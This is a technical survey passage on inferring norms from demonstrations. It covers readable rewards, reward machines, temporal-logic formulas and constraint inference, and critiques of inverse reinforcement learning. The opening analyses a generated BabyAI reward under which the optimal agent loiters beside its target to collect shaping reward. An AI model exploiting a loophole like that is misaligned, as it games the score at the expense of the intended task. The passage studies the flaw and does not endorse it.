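This happens in one of the published BabyAI programs, which gives 100 when the agent faces its target and otherwise $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the target. An agent standing next to the target but facing another way gets 0.5 at every step, and facing the target ends the episode. Sapora and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 in BabyAI, so delaying success by one step reduces the discounted value of the final 100 by about 0.1 but adds 0.5. The best plan under this reward is therefore to wait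 next to the target until time has almost run out. If the program had added the distance bonus as potential shaping, with $\Phi = 1/(1+d)$, each step of waiting would have given $0.999 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.0005$.

GRACE's agents reached the red ball every time, so they probably never discovered the benefit of waiting. Still, a reader could easily understand every line of this program without noticing the problem, because it depends on a discount factor that isn't in the code.

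In other cases, GRACE's rewards omitted part of the task. For the task with two doors, it often generated rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. For SortColors, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, no matter where they landed. Sapora and colleagues report that adding a recording of the mistake to the negative examples easily fixes such errors, but somebody has to notice the mistake or an agent has to make it during training. The choice of examples may have contributed to the problem with the doors, because in BabyAI GRACE treats only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example. By then both doors are open, and only the agent's position indicates which one it opened first.

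## Whether a reward can express a norm that depends on history

A rule to open the red door before the blue one depends on history, so a reward can't enforce it if its input shows only that both doors are open. Writing the reward as a tree or a program doesn't help, because the input still doesn't include the order in which the doors were opened. Many ordinary norms also depend on history, such as paying before leaving a shop. Arnold and colleagues use such norms to argue that IRL is not enough to teach an agent to behave ethically.

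### Norms, rewards and accounts of an action

A preference ranks outcomes and a reward gives them numbers, so a large enough gain in one place makes up for a loss in another. But profiting from breaking a norm doesn't normally excuse breaking it. Not all norms are absolute, though. Arnold and colleagues point out that some work like taboos, which people mainly have to avoid breaking, while others, such as kindness to children, are aspirations that people can meet to varying degrees.

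Arnold and colleagues say that people consider norms, intentions, reasons and counterfactuals when they judge an action. If somebody opens a fire hydrant, the neighbours will want to know what the person means to do and why, for example to get water, put out a fire and keep people safe. During a drought, a norm against using water may conflict with the need to put out the fire. The neighbours' judgment also depends on what else the person could have done, and on whether that person would have opened the hydrant on an ordinary day.

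Watching behaviour often doesn't answer these questions. A person who calls a nurse for a patient in pain and one who holds the patient's hand are following the same norm. An agent that has learned to stand in a queue could explain itself by describing what it learned, saying that it wants a ticket, or citing the rule for queueing. Arnold and colleagues argue that IRL provides no such explanation, because it gives people no rules or values to look up, question and change. They want people to be able to correct an agent while it is acting, before a mistake gets worse.

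This criticism is fair to a behavioural clone or a reward stored in a large network, but less fair to a readable reward. In the intensive-care study, a doctor could object to the emphasis on creatinine, and the researchers could have changed it. A readable reward can also supply practical reasons for an action, since planning with it shows what reward the action leads to. But it doesn't show what a number stands for. A penalty for opening the hydrant could represent the drought rule or just the price of water.

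### Two norms and three states

Arnold and colleagues also have a more technical objection, based on an MDP with three states. They use abstract symbols, but we can picture a nurse who is at Ann's bedside, in the corridor or at Ben's bedside. From either bedside, the only action leads back to the corridor. In the corridor, the nurse chooses between visiting Ann and visiting Ben. There are two norms:

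- After seeing Ann, the nurse must return to the corridor and then visit Ben.
- After seeing Ben, the nurse must return to the corridor and then not visit Ben.

A nurse who starts at Ann's bedside and obeys both norms visits Ben, Ann, Ben, Ann and so on. The argument against IRL has four premises:

1. Obeying the norms requires different actions on different visits to the corridor.
2. IRL looks for a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.
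3. Any such reward is highest, in total, for some policy that always takes the same action in the corridor.
4. Any policy of that kind breaks the norms half the time.

Arnold and colleagues conclude that no such reward captures the norm-abiding behaviour.

The first two premises are true of this environment and of standard IRL, and the third is a textbook result about MDPs. The fourth understates how often the policies it describes break the norms. A nurse who always picks Ben matches the obedient nurse's list on half the visits, but the nurse's own choices determine what the norms require next. Always picking Ben therefore breaks a norm on every visit to the corridor except the first, and always picking Ann breaks one on every visit.

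A nurse who chooses at random does better. After the first choice, obeying the norms means never making the same choice twice in a row. If the nurse picks Ben with probability $x$, the chance of a repeat is $x^2 + (1-x)^2$, which reaches its minimum of $1/2$ when $x = 1/2$. So no policy without memory can get the long-run rate of breaches below 50%.

### What the example proves

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Under premise 3, some fixed choice is always among the best policies, but alternation can be equally good. For example, if the reward is constant, every policy is optimal, including alternation.

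The exact result takes only a little algebra. Let $V_{\text{Ben}}$ be the discounted return, from the first arrival in the corridor, for a nurse who always visits Ben, and $V_{\text{Ann}}$ the return for one who always visits Ann. Every round trip takes two steps, so a nurse who alternates, starting with Ben, gets

$$V_{\text{alternate}} = \frac{V_{\text{Ben}} + \gamma^2\, V_{\text{Ann}}}{1 + \gamma^2}.$$

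This is a weighted average of the other two returns, so it can't be higher than both, and it equals the larger one only if the two are the same. In that case the round trips are worth the same, and every possible sequence of visits ties. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call a reward trivial when all policies tie under it. ("Markovian" means the reward has no memory.) So only a trivial reward without memory can make the norm-abiding behaviour optimal, and none makes it strictly best.

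Potential shaping can disguise a trivial reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 10 at Ben's bedside, visiting Ben gives a reward of 9 and leaving him gives a reward of $-10$, so a quick reader might think the expert prefers Ben.

The example also suggests that IRL would fail to learn the rule of alternating from recordings of a nurse who obeys it. A long recording contains equal numbers of visits to Ann and Ben, so a maximum-entropy learner would infer that the two are worth the same, and an agent trained on that reward would have no reason to alternate. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) cites earlier, larger experiments in which standard IRL did badly on rewards that depend on history, and often found no reward at all.

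### Adding one bit of memory

The obvious reply is to add to the state whom the nurse saw last. The corridor then becomes two states, "corridor, Ann was last" and "corridor, Ben was last", and a reward can give −1 for visiting the same patient twice in a row and 0 for everything else. A nurse who always follows the norm gets 0, and any policy with some chance of a breach gets less, so following the norm is strictly best. Anybody can also read the rule from the reward.

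Arnold and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that the state would have to contain the agent's whole history to cover every conceivable norm. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, so it couldn't generalise from what it had seen. To avoid this, somebody would have to store only the morally relevant history ("moral splitting") or merge histories that are morally alike ("moral grouping"). Arnold and colleagues argue that either process would lie outside IRL.

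### Reward machines

A reward machine is a way of keeping this memory small and separate from the environment's own states. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a finite-state machine that specifies a reward. It has a fixed set of nodes, each of which stands for something the agent may need to remember. A labelling function $L$ turns each new state $s'$ into a label, such as "visiting Ben". The current node $u$ and the label then determine the reward and the next node:

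$$r = \delta_r(u, L(s')), \qquad u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')).$$

The nurse's two norms need a machine with two nodes, which starts in the first:

| Node | Enters corridor | Visits Ann | Visits Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann was last | 0 | −1 | 0, switch to "Ben was last" |
| Ben was last | 0 | 0, switch to "Ann was last" | −1 |

The reward depends on history if we look only at where the nurse is. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that this hidden dependence disappears once we treat the environment's state and the machine's node as one state. Standard planning and learning algorithms then work as usual.

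Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions. They can't count without limit, so a rule that an agent must return exactly as many books as it has borrowed needs a node for each possible number of books. A machine that has to remember ten independent yes-or-no facts may need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ nodes, and a table with that many rows is too long for a person to take in. The reader also has to trust the labels, since a rule about "visiting Ben" works only if the nurse's visits to him are identified correctly.

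### Learning the memory from demonstrations

People can write a reward machine by hand and use IRL to fill in the numbers, as Zhou and Li do. More recent methods try to learn the machine itself.

Topper and colleagues extend Bayesian IRL to infer reward machines from an expert's behaviour. Their program starts with a random machine, changes some of its entries and tends to keep changes that make the expert's behaviour more probable. Its prior favours machines in which most events earn nothing and leave the node unchanged. In three small grid worlds, agents trained on the inferred machines did at least as well as the expert. When the task was to bring coffee to an office without bumping into decorations, the agent averaged 0.68 and the expert 0.55. The agent could outscore the expert because the expert was designed to make occasional mistakes.

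The method still needs someone to supply the labels, the possible reward values and the correct number of nodes. Topper and colleagues didn't see what averaging several machines would mean, so the method returns only the most probable machine it found, and a reader doesn't learn which others were nearly as probable. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the method isn't guaranteed to identify the right machine.

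Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, work out how much memory is needed from the expert's behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Find pairs of histories that lead to the same state but after which the expert acts differently.
2. Require the machine to be in different nodes after the two histories in each pair.
3. Use a logic solver to look for a machine with one node that meets these requirements, then two nodes, and so on.
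4. Combine the machine with the environment and infer the reward values with ordinary IRL.

In the nurse's corridor, the expert alternates between visiting Ann and Ben. Accounting for this takes two nodes, because each visit depends on whom the expert saw last. The method would therefore find this missing bit of information without anyone naming it.

Shehab and colleagues prove that, given long enough histories and the expert's exact action probabilities, the method recovers a machine that explains the expert's behaviour after every history. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a 16-square grid, the proof requires histories of up to 256 steps. Six steps were enough in practice, and the six machines that fitted differed only in the names of their nodes.

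The method also works with recordings instead of exact probabilities. The solver then satisfies as many of the requirements as it can, because chance differences in the data will make some of them wrong. Shehab and colleagues applied this version to 200 recordings of thirsty mice in a dark maze. Limited to two nodes, it found a single machine, which fits mice that first head for the water and then explore or go home. This matches what biologists had observed, which is the only check available because the mice had no written reward.

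These experiments assume that someone has already labelled the states, for example by marking where the water is. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remove that assumption in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, using a solver that searches for the labels and the machine together. In one test, a robot on a 4-by-4 grid had to carry items from a pick-up point to a drop-off point and avoid a danger zone. The solver recovered the true machine and put every square in the right group, but the groups had no names, so a person would still have to look at the map to see which one is the danger zone.

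The search takes a lot of computing resources even on grids this small. For the patrol task, listing every informative pair of histories up to nine steps long produced about 414 million pairs and took up 24.76 gigabytes. A version that chose which histories to ask about needed 0.147 gigabytes and half the time. Both versions assume that the learner knows exactly how likely the expert is to take each action after each history it considers, and that it is given an upper limit on the number of nodes. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundational step rather than a complete practical method.

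### Does choosing the memory lie outside IRL?

Arnold and colleagues are still right in a narrow sense. Shehab and colleagues' 2025 method finds the memory by inferring an automaton from behaviour, without using the transition probabilities or assuming that the expert is maximising anything. It uses IRL only afterwards, to fill in the rewards. Arnold and colleagues themselves recommended learning automata as an alternative to IRL.

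But this dispute is mostly about the name. Their objection matters less for small problems, because people no longer have to work out which parts of the past are morally relevant before an agent can learn from demonstrations. Searching for the smallest machine does both of the jobs they described, splitting histories when the expert acts differently after them and merging them when nothing in the expert's behaviour requires a distinction.

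The more serious problem is that this search finds what the expert acts on, which may not be what the norm is about. In one of Shehab and colleagues' tests, for example, an expert had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step. Passing through the forbidden arrangement earned 0.2 and then nothing after that. Once either had happened, the expert's actions could no longer change its reward, so it moved the blocks at random in both cases.

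The true machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for having passed through the forbidden arrangement. Because the expert acts the same way in both of these nodes, the method found a three-node machine that fitted equally well. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted. A smaller machine can still give a low reward at the moment of the breach, but it doesn't have to remember afterwards whether the agent broke the norm. Someone reading it to learn whether the expert cared about past breaches could easily get the wrong answer. Demonstrations would reveal more if breaches created later duties, such as apologising or repairing the damage, but an expert who never breaks the norm won't show what those duties are.

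### What other tasks a reward cannot express

A memoryless reward cannot express the nurse's norms because no policy without memory can follow them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show that such a reward can also fail to express a task for which a memoryless policy is good enough. They consider tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and prove that each kind includes tasks that no memoryless reward can express.

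One example is the norm of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. A reward can make "always go north" the best policy, but it can't make all four acceptable policies better than every other policy. To see why, suppose an agent passes through two states, with the same two actions available in each, and must use each action exactly once. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so using the same action twice is also optimal. Conventions have this structure. Everyone may drive on the left or everyone may drive on the right, but a driver who finds both equally good at each junction will sometimes switch.

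Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a task in a known environment or establishes that none exists. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that these limits apply to rewards defined on the environment's states. Giving the agent memory removes many of these limits. For example, an agent that remembers its first direction can receive a penalty for changing it. Another remedy is to use several reward numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this is enough to characterise any set of deterministic policies.

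A reward can always express a task that consists of a single deterministic policy without memory, by giving 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other. That makes the policy optimal, but Skalse and Abate consider optimality too weak a test, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. They ask whether the reward ranks all policies correctly, including the flawed ones that training might produce.

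By this standard, a single reward can't give a norm strict priority over other goals, except in special cases. Arnold and colleagues want this kind of priority, proposing that an agent should maximise reward only among the actions that best satisfy its norms. A large enough penalty can imitate it in one environment, but the size needed depends on how much the agent could gain by breaking the norm. A penalty of 40 stops a shopper from stealing a trinket that is worth 60 and costs 30, but not a watch that is worth 200 and costs 150.

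A record of the agent's history isn't enough to check a counterfactual norm, which concerns what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent can obey this without ever going back, so whether it has obeyed depends on where the environment would let it go. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express the instruction, for instance by penalising each state from which the agent can't return. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses it in every environment.

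Suppose IRL recovered such a reward from an expert who always kept a way out of a building. A person could easily read the list of penalised rooms. If somebody then locked a door, the list would be wrong, and the reader could not tell from it that the rooms were listed because they had no way out.

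## Norms learned as temporal-logic formulas and as constraints

Arnold and colleagues wanted agents to have rules that people can look up, question and change. One way to do this is to learn a norm as a formula in temporal logic, which can express "pay before you leave" directly. Another is to assume the expert's goal is known and infer from the demonstrations which actions the expert had ruled out.

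### Writing a norm in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Its building blocks are propositions, which are simple facts that are true or false at each time step, such as "the shopper is holding the trinket". LTL joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds four operators for time:

| Formula | Meaning | Everyday example |
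|---|---|---|
| G p | p is true now and at every later step | The fire exit is always clear |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step | The rent eventually arrives |
| X p | p is true at the next step | The light turns red next |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true | Seat belts stay on until the plane stops |

"Until" is a little stricter here than in ordinary English, because the second event must eventually happen. If the plane never stops, the last rule is broken even if everyone keeps their belt on.

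A formula can combine these operators. G(borrow → F return) means that whenever somebody borrows a book, they return it later. The norm against shoplifting is G ¬(leave ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought), and "open the red door before the blue one" is ¬blue U red. The nurse's two norms from the last section become G(Ann → X X Ben) and G(Ben → X X ¬Ben), since a round trip takes two steps.

A single observation can show that somebody broke a "never" rule, but no finite recording can show that somebody broke an "eventually" rule, because the event might still happen. A borrower who has kept a book for ten years hasn't yet violated the library's formula. Many recent methods therefore use LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences, in which "eventually" means by the end of the sequence.

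A program can translate an LTL formula into an automaton that tracks the relevant history. An agent can then plan with the formula much as it would with a reward machine.

### Scoring a formula against behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz, who had written the critique of IRL with Arnold, proposed an alternative in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). Their method searches for an LTL formula to explain an expert's behaviour.

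The search needs a measure of how well a recording fits a formula. A simple yes or no would treat a cyclist who takes off a helmet for two steps like one who never wears a helmet. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead use the violation cost, which is the discounted number of time steps one would have to skip for the formula to hold:

$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{N:\ \tau\setminus N \,\models\, \varphi} \ \sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t .$$

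Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions, $N$ is a set of steps to skip, and $\tau\setminus N \models \varphi$ means the formula $\varphi$ is true of the remaining steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cyclist without a helmet at steps 1 and 3 has a violation cost of 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. A cyclist who never wears a helmet has a violation cost of 10, the highest possible.

This measures how long a violation lasts, not how serious it is. A one-step theft gets a penalty of at most 1, while three steps in the wrong queue can get a penalty of 2.71.

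Kasenberg and Scheutz score a formula by taking the expert's violation cost and subtracting the expected violation cost of an agent that acts at random. They subtract it because a formula that is always true has zero violation cost for any behaviour, so a low cost alone doesn't make a formula a good explanation. A low score is better, and means that the expert obeys the formula much better than the random agent does. Because the recordings are finite, the program models the expert as acting at random after they end.

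There are two versions of the score. The state-based version considers only which states the expert visited. The action-based version asks what the expert's actions were likely to achieve:

1. For each recording, find the cheapest set of steps to skip.
2. Note which actions the expert took in each state, given the history that the automaton remembers.
3. Build a policy that picks at random among those actions, and among all available actions wherever the expert was never seen.
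4. Calculate the policy's expected violation cost and subtract the random agent's.

Long formulas can fit almost anything, so the search also favours formulas with fewer symbols. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 formulas, alters them and swaps parts between them, and keeps the best for the next round. After 50 rounds it returns the formulas for which no other formula in that run was both shorter and a better fit. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran each search 20 times and considered only formulas that begin with "always".

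### An expert who tries and mostly fails

SlimChance, the first test, has two states, good and bad. Trying leads to the good state 1 time in 100, and not trying never does. The expert's rule is "always good", so the expert tries at every step. In three recordings of ten steps each, the expert reached the good state once.

With the state-based score, the true formula was among the best trade-offs in only 2 of the 20 runs. In the other 18, the search returned "always false", which no behaviour can satisfy. A random agent tries half the time and reaches the good state about once in 200 steps, while the expert reaches it about once in 100. Thirty steps are far too few to show this difference, and thirty of the expert's would include no visit to the good state about 74% of the time.

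The two formulas had practically the same score, about −0.314. By the definition of violation cost, "always false" should score exactly zero, because the expert and the random agent both violate it at every step. The tie is therefore probably due partly to how the program handled a formula that nothing can satisfy, and not only to bad luck.

With the action-based score, the search found the true formula in all 20 runs. The expert tried every time, and trying is the only way to reach the good state. Scoring actions is an advantage for learning norms, since people often do what a norm asks and still fail through no fault of their own.

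The true formula still wasn't the best fit. It scored −0.462 (lower is better), while "always good now or at the next step" scored −0.940 and appeared in five runs. The longer formula scores about twice as well because each visit to the good state satisfies it for two steps instead of one. Kasenberg and Scheutz let the system's designer decide how much extra length a better fit is worth.

### A simpler rule than the true one

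In CleaningWorld, a robot vacuums a dirty room and has to recharge its battery. Its true rule is G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which means it should vacuum at every step until the room is clean. The robot starts with five units of dirt and a battery level of three. In the recordings it vacuums twice, recharges, vacuums twice more and recharges again, which leaves one unit of dirt.

| Formula | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs that returned it |
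|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clean: G roomClean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | 20 of 20 |
| Always clean again eventually: G F roomClean | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | 20 of 20 |
| True rule: G((X vacuum) U roomClean) | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | 0 of 20 |

The search did generate the true rule, but rejected it because "always clean again eventually" was shorter and had a slightly better score.

Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas, especially "always clean", may describe the robot better than its actual rule because they lead to the same trajectories. This is plausible for "always clean". Every step in a dirty room violates it, so a robot that follows it will clean as soon as it can. But "always clean again eventually" has a violation cost of zero however long the robot sits on its charger first, provided that it cleans the room in the end.

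Whether "always clean" is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. If the robot will only ever work in this room, the formula is a good summary of what it will do. But if the norm is about vacuuming, the formula is wrong, and the error would matter once the robot could sweep dirt under a rug. The recordings can't show whether the norm is about cleaning or vacuuming, because vacuuming is the only way to clean in CleaningWorld. The formula is easy to read, but it has the same problem as rewards that fit one environment equally well and imply different behavior in another.

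These tests also don't show that LTL can recover norms that ordinary rewards can't. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that a reward function could represent the goal in both tests, and that IRL would probably find it faster. CleaningWorld has only 77 states, but a search with the action-based score took about nine hours on average. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so the search is more likely to find a short, fairly good explanation than a long, better one.

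### Learning from good examples

Later methods narrowed the search by assuming more about the form a norm can take. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) considers only formulas made of three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, tasks the expert must complete, and tasks that must come before others. As in Bayesian IRL, the method assigns each candidate formula a probability, so a reader can also see the alternatives to the most probable one.

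The update favours strict formulas. If two formulas fit every demonstration and one has an extra clause, each demonstration doubles the odds in favour of the stricter one, so ten demonstrations multiply those odds by 1,024. Without this preference, the program tended to choose simple formulas that fit everything but ruled out little.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. The rules were to keep their wrists away from the centrepiece, put out the right items for the meal, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The inferred formulas shared over 90% of their clauses with the true one. But with one of the priors, the most probable formula also required people to place the fork before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this, but people happened to do it in 67 of the 71 demonstrations.

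Shah and colleagues class such extra clauses as harmless because a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly. But the extra clauses misstate the norm, and someone trying to learn the norm from the formula alone can't tell them from the correct ones.

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) studies what a program can learn from examples that contain no violations. This is common in practice, since producing a violation, such as a car crash, can be dangerous. Roy and colleagues look for a formula that fits every recording and allows as little other behaviour as possible. They also limit the formula's length, because otherwise it could end up permitting only the recorded sequences. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz, they don't need a model of the environment to simulate random behaviour.

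The length limit affects how strict the norm is. If every customer in the recordings paid by card, a short formula might only have room for "pay before leaving", while a longer one could add "by card". Several equally strict formulas may also fit the recordings, and the method returns just one. An early result by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold shows that positive examples alone can't guarantee finding the exact formula.

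### Asking an agent about its rules

Kasenberg and Scheutz's group at Tufts University next looked at how an agent could explain its norms in conversation. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that goes shopping for glasses and a watch but can afford only one. The robot has a rule against leaving with anything it hasn't paid for and a less important rule to leave with everything. It buys the glasses and leaves.

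If a person asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the program constructs a sequence of actions in which the robot picks up both items, pays for the watch and walks out. It compares this sequence with what the robot did, finds that the new sequence breaks the more important rule, and explains this in plain English. If the alternative had been equally good, such as buying the watch instead of the glasses, the program would report that. In an evaluation, people found the robot easier to understand with these explanations than with simpler versions, and trusted it more to obey norms.

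The group also changed how it measured violations. It now measures a theft by the number of items stolen, not the number of time steps the theft takes, and no amount of success on a less important rule can make up for breaking a more important one.

A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), describes a system that lets people add and remove a robot's rules in conversation. They can also ask the robot what it would have done without a particular rule, which is close to what Arnold and colleagues had asked for. Because the robot plans with the same rules that it reports, its answers describe its actual objectives. But people wrote those rules, so the experiments don't show that learned formulas would be as easy to discuss. The system handles only simple formulas with a single "always" or "eventually", and it doesn't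 stop a malicious user from removing the rule against theft.

In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) also have people write the formulas, but use demonstrations to learn how much each one matters. Their logic works with measurements such as distance, so they can measure the margin by which a demonstration satisfies each rule, and they give more weight to rules satisfied by wider margins. This can be misleading, because a robot arm in an empty workspace stays far from obstacles even if no one cares about avoiding them.

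### What has become faster

Searches for short formulas now take seconds or minutes. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a program that learns a formula by asking a person about examples. It lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far. It then takes its best guess and another formula from the list and constructs a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids. It asks the person whether that sequence is acceptable, and the answer rules out one of the two formulas.

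For example, a robot might have to deliver each object before picking up the next. At one point, the program's guess required only that a delivery follow every pickup. The program presented a sequence with two pickups and then a delivery, and the person rejected it, which ruled out that guess. The program found the full rule after 16 questions.

In tests with 36 target formulas, the program identified every one when it compared all the candidates, of which there were up to 5.1 million. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when it could invent any sequence, and 2.5 when it could use only sequences that were possible in a given environment.

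These results are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. A simulated teacher with access to the true formula answered every question correctly. The program was also given the length of the formula to within one symbol, and each formula contained at most three propositions.

If the program can ask only about possible sequences, it can't distinguish between formulas that differ only on impossible ones, and Roy and Huang count such formulas as equivalent. By that standard, "always clean" is equivalent to the true rule in CleaningWorld, because the robot starts in a dirty room without enough charge to clean it in one go, so every possible run violates both. Yes-or-no answers would not distinguish the two rules, whereas violation costs measure how badly each run does.

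Real recordings also contain errors. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each recording with a group of versions that differ in a few entries, and look for a short formula that fits at least one version in most groups. They tested this on an air-conditioning system with the rule that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four tests, the program instead returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied".

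That formula reverses the rule, though a reader who knew roughly how the system should work might well approve it. It would allow the air conditioning to stay off forever in a hot, crowded room, and would forbid running it in an empty room, which the true rule allows. In another test, G ¬x, the rule that x must never happen, came out one letter shorter as ¬x, which forbids x only at the first step.

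Run times have fallen a lot, although the methods receive different information and solve different problems:

| Method | What it receives | Size of the test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Three recordings and a model of the environment | 77 states | About 9 hours |
| Shah and colleagues | 50 demonstrations and a template for the formula | Four or five places to visit, five threats to avoid | About 90 minutes |
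| Fahim and colleagues | Noisy good and bad examples | Three propositions | 7 to 73 seconds |
| Roy and Huang | Answers to its own questions | Three propositions, formulas of seven symbols | About 9 seconds |

The length of the formula and the number of propositions are now bigger obstacles than the size of the environment. Shah and colleagues could work with the positions of real plates and cutlery because their program only needed a true-or-false value for whether each item was in place. Somebody had to define those propositions first, and Roy and Huang's list of candidates still grows very quickly with the length of the formula.

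Language models are starting to help translate written norms into LTL. In Roy and Huang's method, a person can give a hint such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which a language model could translate into LTL. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%, but Roy and Huang assume, without testing, that the translation is right. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses compact language models and symbolic reasoning to turn written requirements into LTL. In both cases, the language model translates a norm that somebody has already put into words and doesn't infer one from behaviour.

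### Inferring prohibitions from options passed up

Many norms are prohibitions that apply while people pursue an ordinary goal. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the reward function for the goal is already known and infer what the expert may not do. If an expert keeps passing up options that would have earned more reward, a constraint probably rules those options out.

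Their method builds on maximum-entropy IRL, in which trajectories with higher rewards are exponentially more likely. A constraint $C$ removes some trajectories and leaves the rest to share the probability. For $N$ recorded trajectories $D$, the probability is

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{\prod_{\xi \in D} e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)^N},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the reward of trajectory $\xi$ and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the trajectories that $C$ still allows. If $C$ forbids any recorded trajectory, the probability is zero. The rewards in the numerator are known, so the best constraint is the one that makes $Z(C)$ smallest. In other words, it removes the behaviour that one would most have expected to see but never did.

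Take a walker who can cross a park in three ways, with a reward of minus the distance. In ten recorded walks, the walker always takes the path:

| Route | Length | Expected share with no prohibitions | Recorded walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 2 | 72.1% | 0 |
| Along the path | 3 | 26.5% | 10 |
| Round the outside | 6 | 1.3% | 0 |

Forbidding the lawn raises the path's expected share to 95.3% and makes the ten walks about 350,000 times more probable. Forbidding only the outside route makes them just 1.14 times more probable. The walks are therefore strong evidence of a rule against walking on the lawn, but almost no evidence about the outside route.

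Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. In the park, with the threshold of 0.1 from their experiments, it would forbid the lawn and then stop.

The algorithm was tested on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from earlier recordings without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred that there was something in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden.

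The inferred constraints are easy to read, since each one refers to a state, an action or a feature. But the method doesn't distinguish between what the expert must not do and what the expert can't do. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits would appear in the same list, though only the speed limit is a norm.

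The method also depends heavily on assuming the right reward. If the walker takes the path because it is prettier, but the assumed reward counts only distance, the algorithm will infer a rule against crossing the lawn. In the shop, it will infer a rule against theft unless the assumed reward already includes a large enough fine.

The algorithm can't infer a prohibition that even one recording violates, because the rule would make that recording impossible. If one recorded customer in a thousand steals, for example, it can't infer a rule against theft. Scobee and Sastry suggest that future work relax the requirement that every recording obey the inferred rules.

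### Forbidden or never useful

The outside route in the park might be on private land, or it might just be too long to bother with. The recordings look the same in both cases. The same ambiguity appeared in one of Scobee and Sastry's tests, where an agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid from left to right. The true rules banned moving diagonally up and to the left, but the algorithm never found this ban, even with 100 demonstrations, because hardly any agent would have made that move anyway.

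Lowering the threshold would catch more of these prohibitions but also produce more false ones. With no threshold and no other limit, the most probable set of constraints forbids everything the expert didn't do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an objective that penalises the number of constraints, with an adjustable weight to balance the penalty against fit to the demonstrations. Either way, the researcher has to choose a number that sets how surprising an action's absence from the demonstrations must be before the method treats the action as forbidden.

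A prohibition missing from the learned list therefore means something different from a penalty missing from a hand-written reward. If the list doesn't mention the outside route, the walker may simply never have had a reason to use it. An agent with a new goal, such as delivering a parcel to a house on that side of the park, might cross private land without breaking any rule on its list.

Research since then has extended the approach without removing this ambiguity. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation, and its title has become the name of the field. Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, infers constraints from recorded trajectories at simulated junctions and expresses them as logical rules, including rules for traffic lights and giving way to the right. Another of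 Baert's methods uses a decision tree to describe where experts go as a set of ranges, such as an interval of speeds. The ranges are easy to read, but an expert may stay within them out of habit, convenience or obligation.

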